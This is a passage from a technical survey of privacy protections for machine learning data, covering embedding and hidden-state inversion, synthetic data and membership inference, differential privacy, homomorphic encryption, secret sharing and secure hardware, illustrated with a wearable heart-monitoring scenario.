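Adding noise to embeddings is a common defence. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes Gaussian noise as effective against standard attacks, with little effect on the embeddings' usefulness. It then presents an attack that trains a network on noisy embeddings alone to remove the noise, then reconstructs the text from the cleaned embeddings. As with heart-rate traces, noise weak enough to keep embeddings useful gives almost no formal protection. For an embedding of length 1 with 1,536 numbers, differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would require noise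 about 300 times as large as a typical entry.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defence, which multiplies all of a user's embeddings by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number and the original embeddings all have length 1, as many commercial ones do, the coordinator can undo the defence by dividing each embedding by its length.

### Recovering prompts from hidden states

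In split inference, a participant's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the intermediate results to the coordinator, which runs the rest. For a language model, these results are its hidden states, one list of numbers for each token of the prompt. The device never sends the text itself, and each layer transforms the numbers further, so the hidden states may seem to retain little of the wording.

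Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a language model's hidden states almost always preserve all the information in the prompt. Many steps inside the model can map different numbers to the same result, as ReLU does in ObfNet. But prompts consist of tokens from a fixed list, and two different prompts almost never lead to the same final state. The researchers ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final state. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from hidden states in a number of steps proportional to the prompt's length.

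This is feasible because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker with the model can try every possible first token and keep the one that reproduces the first state, then do the same for each later token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of 40 tokens takes at most two million attempts, whereas trying every possible 40-token prompt would take 50,000⁴⁰.

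The proof treats the model's numbers as exact, but computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also mentions this limitation. The proof also doesn't show that a prompt stays recoverable if the device adds noise to the states before sending them. The device could add enough noise to make several tokens equally plausible, but the coordinator's layers would then process the same ambiguous states.

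Other attacks don't rely on exact matching. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studied models whose layers run on several parties' machines, and inferred the words from how hidden states cluster. Its three attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker has. Two recovered more than 90% of the prompt, and the third recovered more than half in most cases. The models included Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5, both small enough that a participant could consider running them entirely on her own device and sending no hidden states.

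## Sending synthetic data in place of records

Each encoding in the previous section corresponds to one real record, so an attacker can try to reverse it to recover that record. Synthetic data removes that correspondence. A clinic can fit a statistical model to its patients' records, draw artificial records from the model, and send only those to the coordinator. The coordinator trains on them with ordinary software, and nobody has to manage keys or exchange further messages. The artificial records can still reveal facts about real patients, because the model was fitted to their records.

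### A table with four counts

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients and wants to share whether each one runs and whether each has a heart condition. It adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 to the four counts. Each patient falls into only one cell, so noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 protects the whole table. The clinic then replaces negative counts with zero and divides by the new total, 105:

| Group | True count | With noise | Negatives removed | Share |
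|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, no condition | 40 | 42 | 42 | 40% |
| Doesn't run, no condition | 41 | 42 | 42 | 40% |
| Doesn't run, condition | 18 | 21 | 21 | 20% |
| Runs, condition | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0% |

Finally, it draws artificial patients with these probabilities. A hundred draws might give 37, 43, 20 and 0. Only the first step uses the true counts, so the later steps can't weaken the guarantee.

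Drawing the synthetic records also adds error. In a sample of 100, a 40% share varies by about five percentage points, which is more than the noise changed it. A coordinator that needs only these four numbers would get more accurate values from the noisy table.

The one runner with a heart condition has disappeared. With this much noise, a count of one falls to zero or below about 30% of the time. If the noise were drawn again, the table might show three or four such patients.

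### Building large tables from small ones

Twenty attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, and noise would hide the counts of the few that occur. Most methods for tabular data therefore count combinations of only a few attributes at a time. Statisticians call each table of these counts a marginal. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and the marginal for each pair has 100 cells.

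*Winning the NIST Contest* (2021) describes a three-step template: choose marginals, count them with noise, and generate records that fit the noisy counts. Its MST method chooses pairs of attributes that connect all the attributes in a tree. Suppose the tree links age to running and running to heart disease. The clinic first draws an artificial patient's age, then draws whether the patient runs based on age, and then draws whether the patient has heart disease based only on running, so the artificial records lose any direct link between age and heart disease.

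AIM, which McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, introduced, chooses its marginals one by one:

1. It scores each candidate by how badly the current model fits it, how much noise a new count would add and how relevant the marginal is to the intended use.
2. It picks one at random, with a probability proportional to e^(ε × score / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one patient can change a score. Always picking the highest score could reveal something about a patient.
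3. It counts the chosen marginal with Gaussian noise.
4. It refits the model and repeats until it has used up the total privacy loss allowed.

To refit, it looks for the distribution p that minimises

Σᵢ (1/σᵢ) ‖Mᵢ(p) − μᵢ‖²

where μᵢ is a noisy marginal, σᵢ the size of its noise and Mᵢ(p) the marginal that p would produce. In McKenna and colleagues' tests, AIM reduced the error by a factor of 1.6 on average compared with the next best method. Sensor readings need some preparation before AIM can count them. *PRISMA* (2026), which synthesises data from cars, runs AIM on a derived representation of the data.

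Marginals miss patterns that appear only when many attributes combine. Suppose a label is 1 when an odd number of three yes-or-no attributes are "yes", and all eight combinations are equally common. Any table of the label and two of the attributes then has equal counts in every cell, although all three attributes together determine the label. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) used larger versions of this problem as a stress test, and the leading methods quickly failed.

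They also found that the usual benchmark datasets contain few such patterns. Letting decision trees combine more attributes typically changed their accuracy by less than 1%. Marginal methods therefore have a good reputation partly because the benchmarks are easy.

### Generative networks and Private Evolution

A generative network can capture more complicated patterns. To protect the training records, the clinic caps the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum before each update. Training takes many updates, and each uses part of the total ε. McKenna and colleagues left generative adversarial networks (GANs) out of their comparison because published ones rarely beat simple baselines. Tran and colleagues report that, for tables, newer methods based on language models perform closer to marginal methods but still worse.

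Private Evolution avoids training altogether. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images. It needs only query access to an existing generator that can produce random examples and variations on a given example:

1. The generator produces a set of random candidates.
2. Each private record votes for the candidate most similar to it.
3. The clinic adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the most votes.
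4. The generator produces variations on these, and the next round begins.

Each record has one vote per round, so moderate noise can hide it. The generator never receives a real record, so its provider doesn't have to be trusted, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out. But votes can't help if none of the candidates resembles the private data. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) reports that the method then lags far behind generators trained on the data. Signals from an unusual medical sensor could easily be unlike any of the candidates.

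*Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) tried the method on tables, using a language model to write the rows, with disappointing results. Tran and colleagues replaced the language model with simple random changes to the entries. Their version ran up to 28 times faster than AIM, and classifiers trained on its data were up to 10% more accurate than those trained on AIM's.

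### Rare values and memorised records

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found a simple leak in synthetic census records. Only one person in the real data had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When CTGAN, a GAN for tables, trained on data that included this person, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained that value, compared with none when it trained without them. Anyone who knew where this person came from could search the synthetic data for that value to find out whether they were in the real data.

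A generator can also memorise whole records. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, tested for this with attacks on two groups: people whose records the generator had used, and other people from the same population. The attacker knew everything about a person except whether their income was high or low, and trained classifiers on the released data to guess it. The score gives extra weight to the rarer answer, and guessing scores 50:

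| Released data | People in the data | Other people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, rare ones deleted | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

The scores for other people measure what anyone could infer from general patterns, as with Alice the smoker. TabDDPM and Synthpop reveal about the same amount this way, but TabDDPM, a diffusion model that makes records by gradually removing noise, also memorised many of the people it was trained on.

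CTGAN shows almost no memorisation in this test, although Yao and colleagues found the Dutch leak in its output for the same census. An average over 1,000 people can be close to zero even when one of them is completely exposed.

### Guessing who was in the data

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, measured membership inference for individual people. Their test is a game:

1. The attacker names a target.
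2. The researchers draw 999 other records and toss a coin to decide whether to add the target or someone else.
3. They fit a generator and give the attacker 1,000 synthetic records.
4. The attacker says whether the target was in the real data.

The attacker prepares with 10,000 other real records. It fits its own generators with and without the target, then trains a classifier to tell their outputs apart from summary statistics such as averages and correlations. Stadler and colleagues define the privacy gain as

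1 − (share of members recognised − share of non-members wrongly flagged)

A gain of 1 means the synthetic data does not help the attacker, and a gain of 0 means it exposes the target as much as the real records would.

The experiments used US census data and Texas hospital records, with five random targets and five unusual ones in each dataset. The random targets had almost perfect protection. Of the five unusual hospital patients, four had a gain below 0.8 with all three generators in one of the attacks, and one had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN.

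Ten targets per dataset are too few to show how common such exposure is. Yao and colleagues later attacked all 1,000 people in a census sample, using a generator called BayNet, which models links between attributes. The attack's AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. The researchers trained 1,000 generators for each target, so a coordinator would need a strong reason to attack many people this way.

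Stadler and colleagues also compared BayNet with ordinary anonymisation, using an NHS England procedure with k = 10. Anonymisation protected unusual patients when it deleted their records, but left the others exposed. Under anonymisation, three of the five patients had a gain of 0.3 or less in at least one attack. BayNet raised these three patients' gains to at least 0.48 in the simplest attack, but lowered another patient's gain from 1 to 0.62 in one attack.

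They conclude that synthetic data offers no better balance between privacy and utility than anonymisation, and that nobody can predict whom it will protect. Golob and colleagues' results are more favourable to synthetic data, since releasing real records without the rare ones leaked the most. Across nine methods, however, the more useful releases tended to leak more.

### Distance to the closest record

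Membership attacks take a lot of computing, so many companies and researchers use a cheaper test. They measure the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one, and do the same for a set of real people whose records the generator never used. The data passes if

d₅(synthetic, training) ≥ d₅(other people, training)

where d₅ is the distance that 5% of the records fall below. Passing means that the closest synthetic records are no closer to the training data than those of strangers.

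Yao and colleagues created more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older generators and three sources of data. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and source, every dataset passed this test and two similar ones. The membership attacks still succeeded, and worked just as well on datasets that passed as on those that failed. All the datasets from two diffusion models also passed. For most of these datasets, an attacker with only the synthetic data identified more than 5% of members without wrongly flagging anyone.

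The Dutch record shows why distance is a poor guide to privacy. The native country is only one of 15 attributes, so it hardly affects the distance, and the synthetic records with the telltale value weren't the closest to the real one. Counting exact copies is also unreliable. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that a match may be harmless because two people can share the same values, and that having no matches doesn't establish privacy.

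Some attacks have the same weakness. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) used AIM with ε = 10 to synthesise data from Oura wearables, and concluded that this effectively prevents membership inference. But its attack relied on the closest distance, and it tested only eight records, four from the wearables and four from a survey.

### Leaks through synthetic text

Synthetic text from a language model can also leak information about the training data in less visible ways. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on film reviews or news articles, planted some test texts among them, and had the model write new texts. An attacker who saw only the new texts tried to tell which test texts had been planted. With ordinary reviews planted 12 times each, the AUROC was 0.74, and with news it was 0.68. An attacker with access to the model itself reached 0.91 on reviews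 and 0.99 on news.

The model rarely repeated whole phrases, but small changes in how often words appeared together gave evidence that a text had been used. In one test with specially written texts, a typical word pair from a planted text appeared 4.5 times in about 685,000 synthetic words, compared with 3.5 times when the text was left out. Most people's messages appear in a dataset only once, so their risk is probably lower, but it may be higher for someone who uses the same phrases in every message.

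*SynBench* (2025) tests synthetic text on outliers, which it describes as plausibly more vulnerable. Meeus and colleagues found, however, that although the model memorised stranger texts better, it was less likely to echo them when writing ordinary reviews. For nearly random text, an attacker with only the synthetic reviews did little better than guessing. An audit that plants only bizarre texts would therefore underestimate the leak.

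### What differential privacy adds

Under differential privacy, a generator must produce "Holland-Netherlands" almost as often without the Dutch person as with them. Stadler and colleagues use a known limit on membership attacks:

share of members recognised − share of non-members wrongly flagged ≤ e^ε − 1

With ε = 0.1 the right side is 0.105, so the privacy gain should be above 0.89 for everyone. But with existing software for the methods PrivBayes and PATEGAN, two of the five unusual hospital patients had a gain below 0.1.

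The theory was sound, but the programs had read the list of possible categories and the highest and lowest values directly from the private records. A country with a single resident then appears on the list only if that person is in the data. A very large hospital bill raises the highest value, which reveals that the bill is in the data. When Stadler and colleagues supplied the categories and ranges from another source, most targets had the promised protection.

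Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, Tran and colleagues' published algorithm uses the exact class proportions in the private data to set the number of synthetic records in each class. This is safe only if those proportions are already public.

Fixing the error can also make the data less useful. With ranges taken from other hospital records, one type of charge averaged 218,000 to 232,000 dollars in BayNet's data, when the true average was about 10,000. With the exact ranges, the error in this average fell from 215,000 to 9,000 dollars, but three of the five unusual patients were poorly protected again.

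The choice of ε matters less for some attacks than the theory suggests. Golob and colleagues tested attacks that reconstruct people's hidden attributes from the output of six differentially private methods. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 improved the attacks' scores on census data by 5.7 to 11.4 points, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed them by at most 3.4 points. At these higher values, the simplicity of the methods hid more than the noise did. The formal guarantee does not ensure this protection, because at ε = 10 it already permits almost perfect membership inference. They also cite earlier work in which membership attacks on two of the methods kept improving up to ε = 1,000.

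Differential privacy makes synthetic data less useful for small groups in particular, because their patterns depend on few records. The noise that hides a rare patient's record also reduces how much that record can help others with the same illness. In one of Stadler and colleagues' tests, adding an unusual patient to the real data made a correct prediction for a similar patient 19 points more likely. With synthetic data from PrivBayes at ε = 1, the increase was 2 points.

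### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

The usual measure of utility is the accuracy of a model that trains on synthetic records and then classifies real ones. Stadler and colleagues predicted which of five levels of mortality risk a hospital patient had:

| Training data | 1,000 records | 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| BayNet | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

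PrivBayes is the differentially private version of BayNet. The privacy protection lowered the score by six points with 1,000 records, but by only half a point with 5,000. Most of the remaining loss came from the model's simplicity. With 1,000 records, anonymised data gave a score of 70.5%, better than either kind of synthetic data.

Numerical data is harder to synthesise well. On Californian housing data, Golob and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic data from MST or AIM at ε = 1 or below predicted worse than always guessing the average. At ε = 10 and above, the models were about half as useful as those trained on real data.

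Private Evolution does better on text. According to Tran and colleagues, it significantly outperformed language models fine-tuned with noisy gradients. They also report leading results on images, though these depend on having a generator that suits the subject. Useful synthetic data can still leak information. Meeus and colleagues found leakage from synthetic reviews and articles that they had checked were good enough to train classifiers.

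### Who fits the generator

A clinic with thousands of patients can fit its own generator, but this doesn't work for one person with a wearable device. A generator fitted to a week of her readings produces data that describes her, and hiding her would take as much local noise as if she sent the readings themselves.

A single hospital may have too few patients with a rare disease to train a generator, or its patients may differ from those elsewhere. If several hospitals pool their records, they must trust the curator who holds them. They can instead train the generator by federated learning. *Federated learning for generating synthetic data* (Little, Elliot and Allmendinger) reviews 69 articles published up to early 2023. Only 21 had synthetic data as their main output, and only six of those produced tables. The updates that the hospitals exchange can still leak information about the records.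 *Secure Multiparty Computation for Synthetic Data Generation from Distributed Data* (Pereira, Pentyala and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the trusted curator with secret sharing.

Private Evolution suits participants with few records because they only have to vote. Apple's method for emails works similarly, but both need a great many participants.

### Distilled data

Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few artificial examples. It adjusts these examples until a model trained on them performs about as well as one trained on all the records, whereas ordinary synthesis is meant to imitate the records themselves. A participant could distil its data locally and send only the result, which also saves bandwidth.

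Researchers disagree about whether distillation protects privacy. In *Privacy for Free* (2022), Dong, Zhao and Lyu argued that it does, citing a theoretical analysis and tests in which membership attacks did poorly. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied the same year that both the analysis and the tests had serious flaws, and that the results gave no statistically significant evidence that distillation protects better than a naive baseline. They also pointed out that differentially private training had already achieved better accuracy with a provably lower success rate for attackers.

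The critics have the stronger case. Distilled images often look unlike any photograph, but this doesn't show that they protect the originals, because InstaHide's encodings looked that way too and were broken. Standard distillation adds no noise and doesn't limit the influence of a single record. Some methods adjust the artificial examples until they produce the same gradients as the real data, and if a category contains only one patient, that patient's own record matches them exactly.

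## What each method hides and what it costs

A clinic can't choose between synthetic data and a secret matrix on accuracy alone, because they hide different things. The table below shows what each method hides from an honest-but-curious coordinator. It covers only message content, since an account name or network address can identify the sender under any method. "Bounded" means that ε limits what the coordinator can learn, but a large ε gives little protection.

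| Method | Identity | Values | Raw form | Labels | Membership | Result | Relies on | Accuracy cost | Computation | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table anonymisation | partly | partly | no | no | partly | no | trusted curator, limited side knowledge | low for large tables, high for small ones | low | none |
| Text anonymisation | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | no | no telling clue left in the text | low, unless a needed detail goes | low for masking, high for rewriting | none |
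| Homomorphic encryption | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | secret key, hard lattice problems | low | very high for the coordinator | high |
| Secret sharing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | servers that never pool their shares | low | medium to high | very high between servers |
| Local noise | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded, if noised | bounded | no | few reports per person | low for simple counts, very high for whole records | low | low |
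| Secret matrices | partly | partly | yes | no | partly | no | secret matrix, no known pairs | low for simple data, high for photographs | low for the device, high for the coordinator | none |
| Learned encodings | partly | partly | often broken | no | partly | no | nobody able to train a decoder | low to medium | medium | low |
| Synthetic data without differential privacy | partly | partly | mostly | partly | partly | no | trusted curator, no memorised records | medium | medium | none |
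| Synthetic data with differential privacy | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded | no | trusted curator, correct software | medium to high, worst for small groups | medium | none |

### Less obvious entries

Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing hide membership only until participants release a trained model, which membership attacks can then target. If only cardiac patients use the app, having an account can also reveal membership.

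Seven of the nine methods let the coordinator see the result, because it runs the model on readable input. A participant can avoid this by running the trained model on her own device, as Jiang and colleagues suggest for devices that are powerful enough. The model's owner must be willing to give her the model.

Most of the network traffic in secret sharing is between the servers. A device that splits its readings into two shares sends only twice as much data as it otherwise would, while the servers may exchange terabytes during training.

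The accuracy of models trained on differentially private synthetic data can depend more on how the curator generates the records than on ε. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) compared five ways of generating records from US income data. At ε = 1, models trained on these records scored from 0.40 to 0.77, depending on the method. Raising ε from 0.2 to 5 changed each method's score by at most 0.19.

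### The Raspberry Pi benchmark

The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues on 14 Raspberry Pi 2 boards covered both training and the classification of 714 test images per board:

| Cost | Secret matrices | Crowd-ML (federated) | CryptoNets (encrypted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: data exchanged per board | 33.6 MB | 117.2 MB | not applicable |
| Training: computing per board | 0.96 s | 367 s | not applicable |
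| Training: computing by the coordinator | 928 s | 1.04 s | not applicable |
| Test images: data sent per board | 5.6 MB | none | 15.0 MB |
| Test images: computing per board | 0.16 s | 4.67 s | 116 hours |
| Test images: computing by the coordinator | 40.9 s | none | not measured |

A board took 2.6 million times as long to encrypt the test images as to multiply them by a secret matrix. But the three systems protect different things. The secret matrix hides the raw form of both training and test images, but the coordinator sees the labels and results. With Crowd-ML, the images and results stay on the board, but the coordinator receives updates that may reveal something about the images. CryptoNets hides the test images and results, but somebody must first train the network on readable images. The benchmark therefore compares how much work each system requires of a small device, but not at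 equal levels of protection.

The two figures for CryptoNets are also hard to reconcile. Encryption took 116 hours, or about 0.75 seconds for each of the 560,000 pixels, as if the board had encrypted every pixel separately. But 15 MB is only about 27 bytes per pixel, far too few for a separate ciphertext.

### Encryption on small devices since 2020

Small devices can now encrypt data in milliseconds. In *Zeppelin*, Islam, Haider and colleagues (2026) encrypted 4,096 numbers in 4.76 milliseconds on a microcontroller, using less than 500 KB of memory. Decrypting a result took 5.38 milliseconds. They cite an earlier library that took 77 milliseconds to encrypt on a Cortex-A7, the type of processor core in the original Raspberry Pi 2.

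A ciphertext with 4,096 slots can hold five digit images, so the 714 test images would fit into 143 ciphertexts. Encrypting them at Zeppelin's speed would take about 0.7 seconds. Zeppelin's settings are probably too small for a network as deep as CryptoNets, and larger settings would take longer, but still far less than 116 hours.

Part of the improvement comes from Zeppelin's use of hardware instructions that process several numbers at once, which made its main calculation about 2.7 times as fast as ordinary code on the same chip. To multiply ciphertexts efficiently, the server also needs helper keys that Zeppelin doesn't generate, so Islam and colleagues assume that a separate trusted computer makes them once, during set-up.

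Message size is harder to reduce. *TFHE-SBC* (2025) describes transciphering, in which the device encrypts its message with an ordinary compact cipher and the server converts it into a homomorphic ciphertext without reading it. This saves bandwidth but tends to increase total delay.

### Encryption and secret sharing on the same models

Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser (2026), in *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning*, ran the same operations with Concrete-ML, which uses homomorphic encryption, and SPU, which uses secret sharing:

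| Operation | Homomorphic encryption | Secret sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 10 features | 0.005 s | 0.079 s |
| Linear regression, 500 features | 0.078 s | 0.079 s |
| Multiplying 100 × 100 matrices | 2.8 s | 0.078 s |
| ReLU on 32 numbers | 8.1 s | 0.048 s |

They recommend encryption for simple models and secret sharing for complex ones such as image networks. But the times for secret sharing apparently leave out real network delays. If a round trip between the servers took 70 milliseconds, a single exchange of messages would nearly double the time for linear regression.

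Their verdict on encrypted image networks applies only to TFHE, the scheme Concrete-ML uses, which bootstraps whenever it computes an activation. In their tests on an ordinary processor, networks with at most 10,000 parameters could take three hours or more on images of 32 × 32 pixels. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang and colleagues used CKKS on a graphics processor to run ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, on encrypted images of the same size in 1.7 seconds.

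For a single image between distant servers, encrypted ResNet-20 was faster than either kind of secret sharing. Function secret sharing took 7.0 seconds, or 9.4 with preparation, and bit-by-bit comparison took 14. With nearby servers, both were much faster than encryption, taking 0.21 and 0.074 seconds respectively, including preparation. On ResNet-50, a larger network, encryption needed an estimated 164 seconds, while bit-by-bit comparison between distant servers took 59, including preparation.

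Keys prepared in advance can make secret sharing look faster than it would be under steady demand. When the distant servers processed 128 images together, function secret sharing handled about six images a second, ten times as many as encryption. Once the stored keys ran out, it processed only 0.4 images a second, which was slower than encryption.

Huang and colleagues also estimated energy use and financial cost. In most settings, encryption used the most energy and bit-by-bit comparison the least. For small models, though, waiting for messages could account for nearly half the energy used by bit-by-bit comparison. At Amazon's cloud prices, the cost of secret sharing depended mainly on how much data the servers exchanged, so an operator that pays for traffic may prefer encryption even where secret sharing is faster.

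### Anonymised and synthetic records in the same study

*A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* (Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues, 2026) repeated a medical study on protected versions of its data. The original study compared two drug combinations for patients with blood clots. Its main measure was the hazard ratio, which is 1 if patients die at the same rate under both treatments.

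The researchers anonymised the records twice, first protecting every attribute and then only those that an attacker was likely to know. They made the synthetic version with software from the company MOSTLY AI:

| Data | Records | Deaths, by treatment | Hazard ratio for death (confidence interval) | Membership score, unusual patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,727 | 49 and 14 | 1.26 (0.69–2.31) | 0.36 |
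| Anonymised, all attributes | 1,099 | 20 and 2 | 2.20 (0.51–9.52) | below 0.01 |
| Anonymised, likely known attributes | 1,333 | 26 and 5 | 2.05 (0.78–5.36) | 0.03 |
| Synthetic | 1,727 | 48 and 16 | 1.09 (0.61–1.92) | 0.14 |

The last column shows an attacker's advantage in telling whether a patient was in the data, averaged over ten unusual patients. A score of 0 means no advantage.

Anonymisation protected these patients better but deleted many of the deaths that the study needed. The synthetic data gave the closest hazard ratio for death but raised the ratio for major bleeding from 1.23 to 2.15, compared with 1.49 in the more lightly anonymised data. The lightly anonymised data had much wider confidence intervals than the original, so the analyst could see that information was missing. The synthetic interval for death was slightly narrower than the original, although synthesis can't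 add information about real patients. A researcher who treated the synthetic records as real would be too confident. Some of the study's authors work for MOSTLY AI.

*Comparison of Three Anonymization Tools for a Health Fitness Study* (Francis, Jurak and colleagues, 2025) checked whether protected data would have led to the same conclusions as an original study of how 713 Slovenian schoolchildren travelled to school and how fit they were. The tools were ARX, which applied k-anonymity with k = 2; CTGAN, a generative network; and SynDiffix, which groups similar values and adds noise.

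Of 16 statements in the original study, the ARX and SynDiffix data each supported 11 and contradicted none, while the CTGAN data supported four and contradicted 11. The CTGAN data also helped an attacker least in inferring the children's fitness, but it put the average distance to school at 7.5 km instead of 3.3 km, so it had little accurate information to leak.

The comparison somewhat favours ARX and SynDiffix, because their developers took part and prepared the data with their own tools, while CTGAN ran with default settings. A commercial product from MOSTLY AI did about as badly as CTGAN on these records, even though the company's software had preserved much of the structure of the insurance claims. A generator that does well on one dataset may therefore not suit another small dataset.

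Anonymising data and generating synthetic data both take little computing. CTGAN needed 32 seconds on a laptop and ARX 2.3 minutes. Will, Scheinert and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Sharing of Data Analytics Runtime Metrics for Performance Modeling*, generated synthetic records of computing jobs in 0.5 to 10 seconds. With 30 or fewer original records, training on synthetic data lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger with more original records. Their method used differential privacy, but they didn't report the privacy parameter ε, so its protection is hard to judge.

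### Combining methods

A secret matrix hides only the readings, and an anonymous network hides only the sender. Using both should prevent the coordinator from seeing the readings or tracing them to an address, but it can still link messages from the same device if the device keeps using the same matrix. For example, Ana's device always turns a particular sitting record into (1, 2), while Ben's turns the same record into (0, 1). If their readings while sitting vary little, the coordinator can sort the messages into two clusters without knowing whose they are. Changing each matrix often would break the links, but the classifier would have to learn every new matrix.

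Jiang and colleagues treat the anonymous network as optional because it may demand too much of small devices. They also propose, but didn't test, dividing participants into groups when there are very many of them. Each group's coordinator would train a model on its matrix-multiplied data, and the coordinators would then combine their models by federated learning.

Secret sharing and differential privacy complement each other. *Enhancing Privacy in AI* (Pentyala, 2025) distinguishes input privacy, which secret sharing provides during the computation, from output privacy, which differential privacy provides when the result is released. Used together, the two methods can replace the trusted curator that differentially private data synthesis normally needs.

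Pereira and colleagues built such a system with an older relative of AIM called MWEM:

1. Hospitals or individual participants split their records into shares and send these to two or more servers.
2. The servers compute the true answers to a list of statistical questions on the shares.
3. They choose a question that the current synthetic data answers badly, with enough randomness to protect each record.
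4. They add Laplace noise to the true answer and reveal only the noisy one.
5. Ordinary software adjusts the synthetic data to fit, and the servers return to step 3.

The servers jointly generate the noise from random bits that each contributes. No single server knows the noise, so none can subtract it. Only the first four steps need secret shares, because the synthetic data depends only on the noisy answers and choices already released.

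Classifiers trained on the output did about as well as those trained on a trusted curator's output. For 12,499 census records with 12 attributes, 40 rounds took a curator 8.5 seconds, three servers 49 seconds and two servers 179 seconds. Three servers that also guarded against one of them cheating took 89 seconds. The extra time is modest for a method that avoids local noise. But if two of the three servers pool their shares, they can read every record.

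Pentyala extends the approach to AIM and to genetic data from leukaemia patients. *FHAIM* (2026) runs AIM under homomorphic encryption instead. *Integrating Homomorphic Encryption and Synthetic Data in FL* (2026) combines methods mainly to reduce the work of encryption. It alternates between federated learning rounds on real data, which encrypt part of each update, and rounds on synthetic data. Training takes longer to converge as a result.

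### Secure hardware

A coordinator can also process readable data inside a protected part of its own processor. The chip encrypts what it writes to memory and keeps the operator's other software out. Before sending anything, the participant's device requests an attestation, a statement that identifies the program running in the protected part and is signed with a key built into the chip. If the program is the expected one, the device encrypts the data so that only this program can read it.

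Inside the chip, the model runs on ordinary numbers, so accuracy doesn't suffer and activation functions don't have to be replaced with polynomials. Large models usually run only slightly slower than on unprotected hardware, whereas homomorphic encryption makes them thousands of times slower. This makes secure hardware practical for services that cryptography can't yet support. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses it for requests too demanding for a phone, and WhatsApp's Private Processing uses it for AI features such as message summaries.

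The participant must trust the chip's manufacturer, the program and the physical security of the building. In 2025, several research teams with physical access to servers recovered secrets from protected programs by placing inexpensive devices between the processors and their memory. In some cases, these secrets included attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can run a different program on an unprotected machine and still pass the participant's check.

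Some of these attacks worked because the same data at the same memory address always produced the same ciphertext. Chip makers generally exclude this kind of physical attack from their security guarantees. That may be acceptable when the threat is a remote hacker or another customer on a rented server, but it is a bigger problem when the coordinator has physical access to the server. A coordinator can watch memory traffic without altering any message in the protocol, and so still fit the honest-but-curious model.

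### Two aims for a wearable system

Suppose wearers want to use an activity classifier but mainly want to stop anyone at the company from seeing their heart-rate traces. A secret matrix suits this aim if each device draws its own matrix, scales every trace to the same length and compresses it to about half its size or less. The company can still see labels such as "walking", which the wearers may accept.

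The alternatives suit this aim less well because local noise would ruin the classifier, a single wearer can't usefully synthesise her own data, and training a full network under encryption is still too slow. The main remaining risk is that the company obtains matching original traces.

Now suppose the wearers don't want the company to learn who has a heart condition, even by inference. The secret matrix is no longer enough, because hiding the raw form of the data doesn't rule out such inferences.

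Homomorphic encryption is practical for a wearer who wants her own risk score if the model is simple, and only she can decrypt the result. Zeppelin encrypts a trace in about five milliseconds, and Taubert and colleagues computed an encrypted linear regression with 100 features in 0.016 seconds. These figures come from different schemes, so they don't describe a finished product, but they suggest that a simple score can be computed quickly.

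To train the risk model, devices could send secret shares of daily summaries to servers run by independent organisations. The servers could then produce differentially private synthetic data, as in the system Pereira and colleagues built, and the company could train the model on this data. The app should also enrol healthy people, so that having an account doesn't imply a heart condition.

Randomised response is enough if the company only wants to know what share of its wearers have the condition, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a server, a key or a chip.
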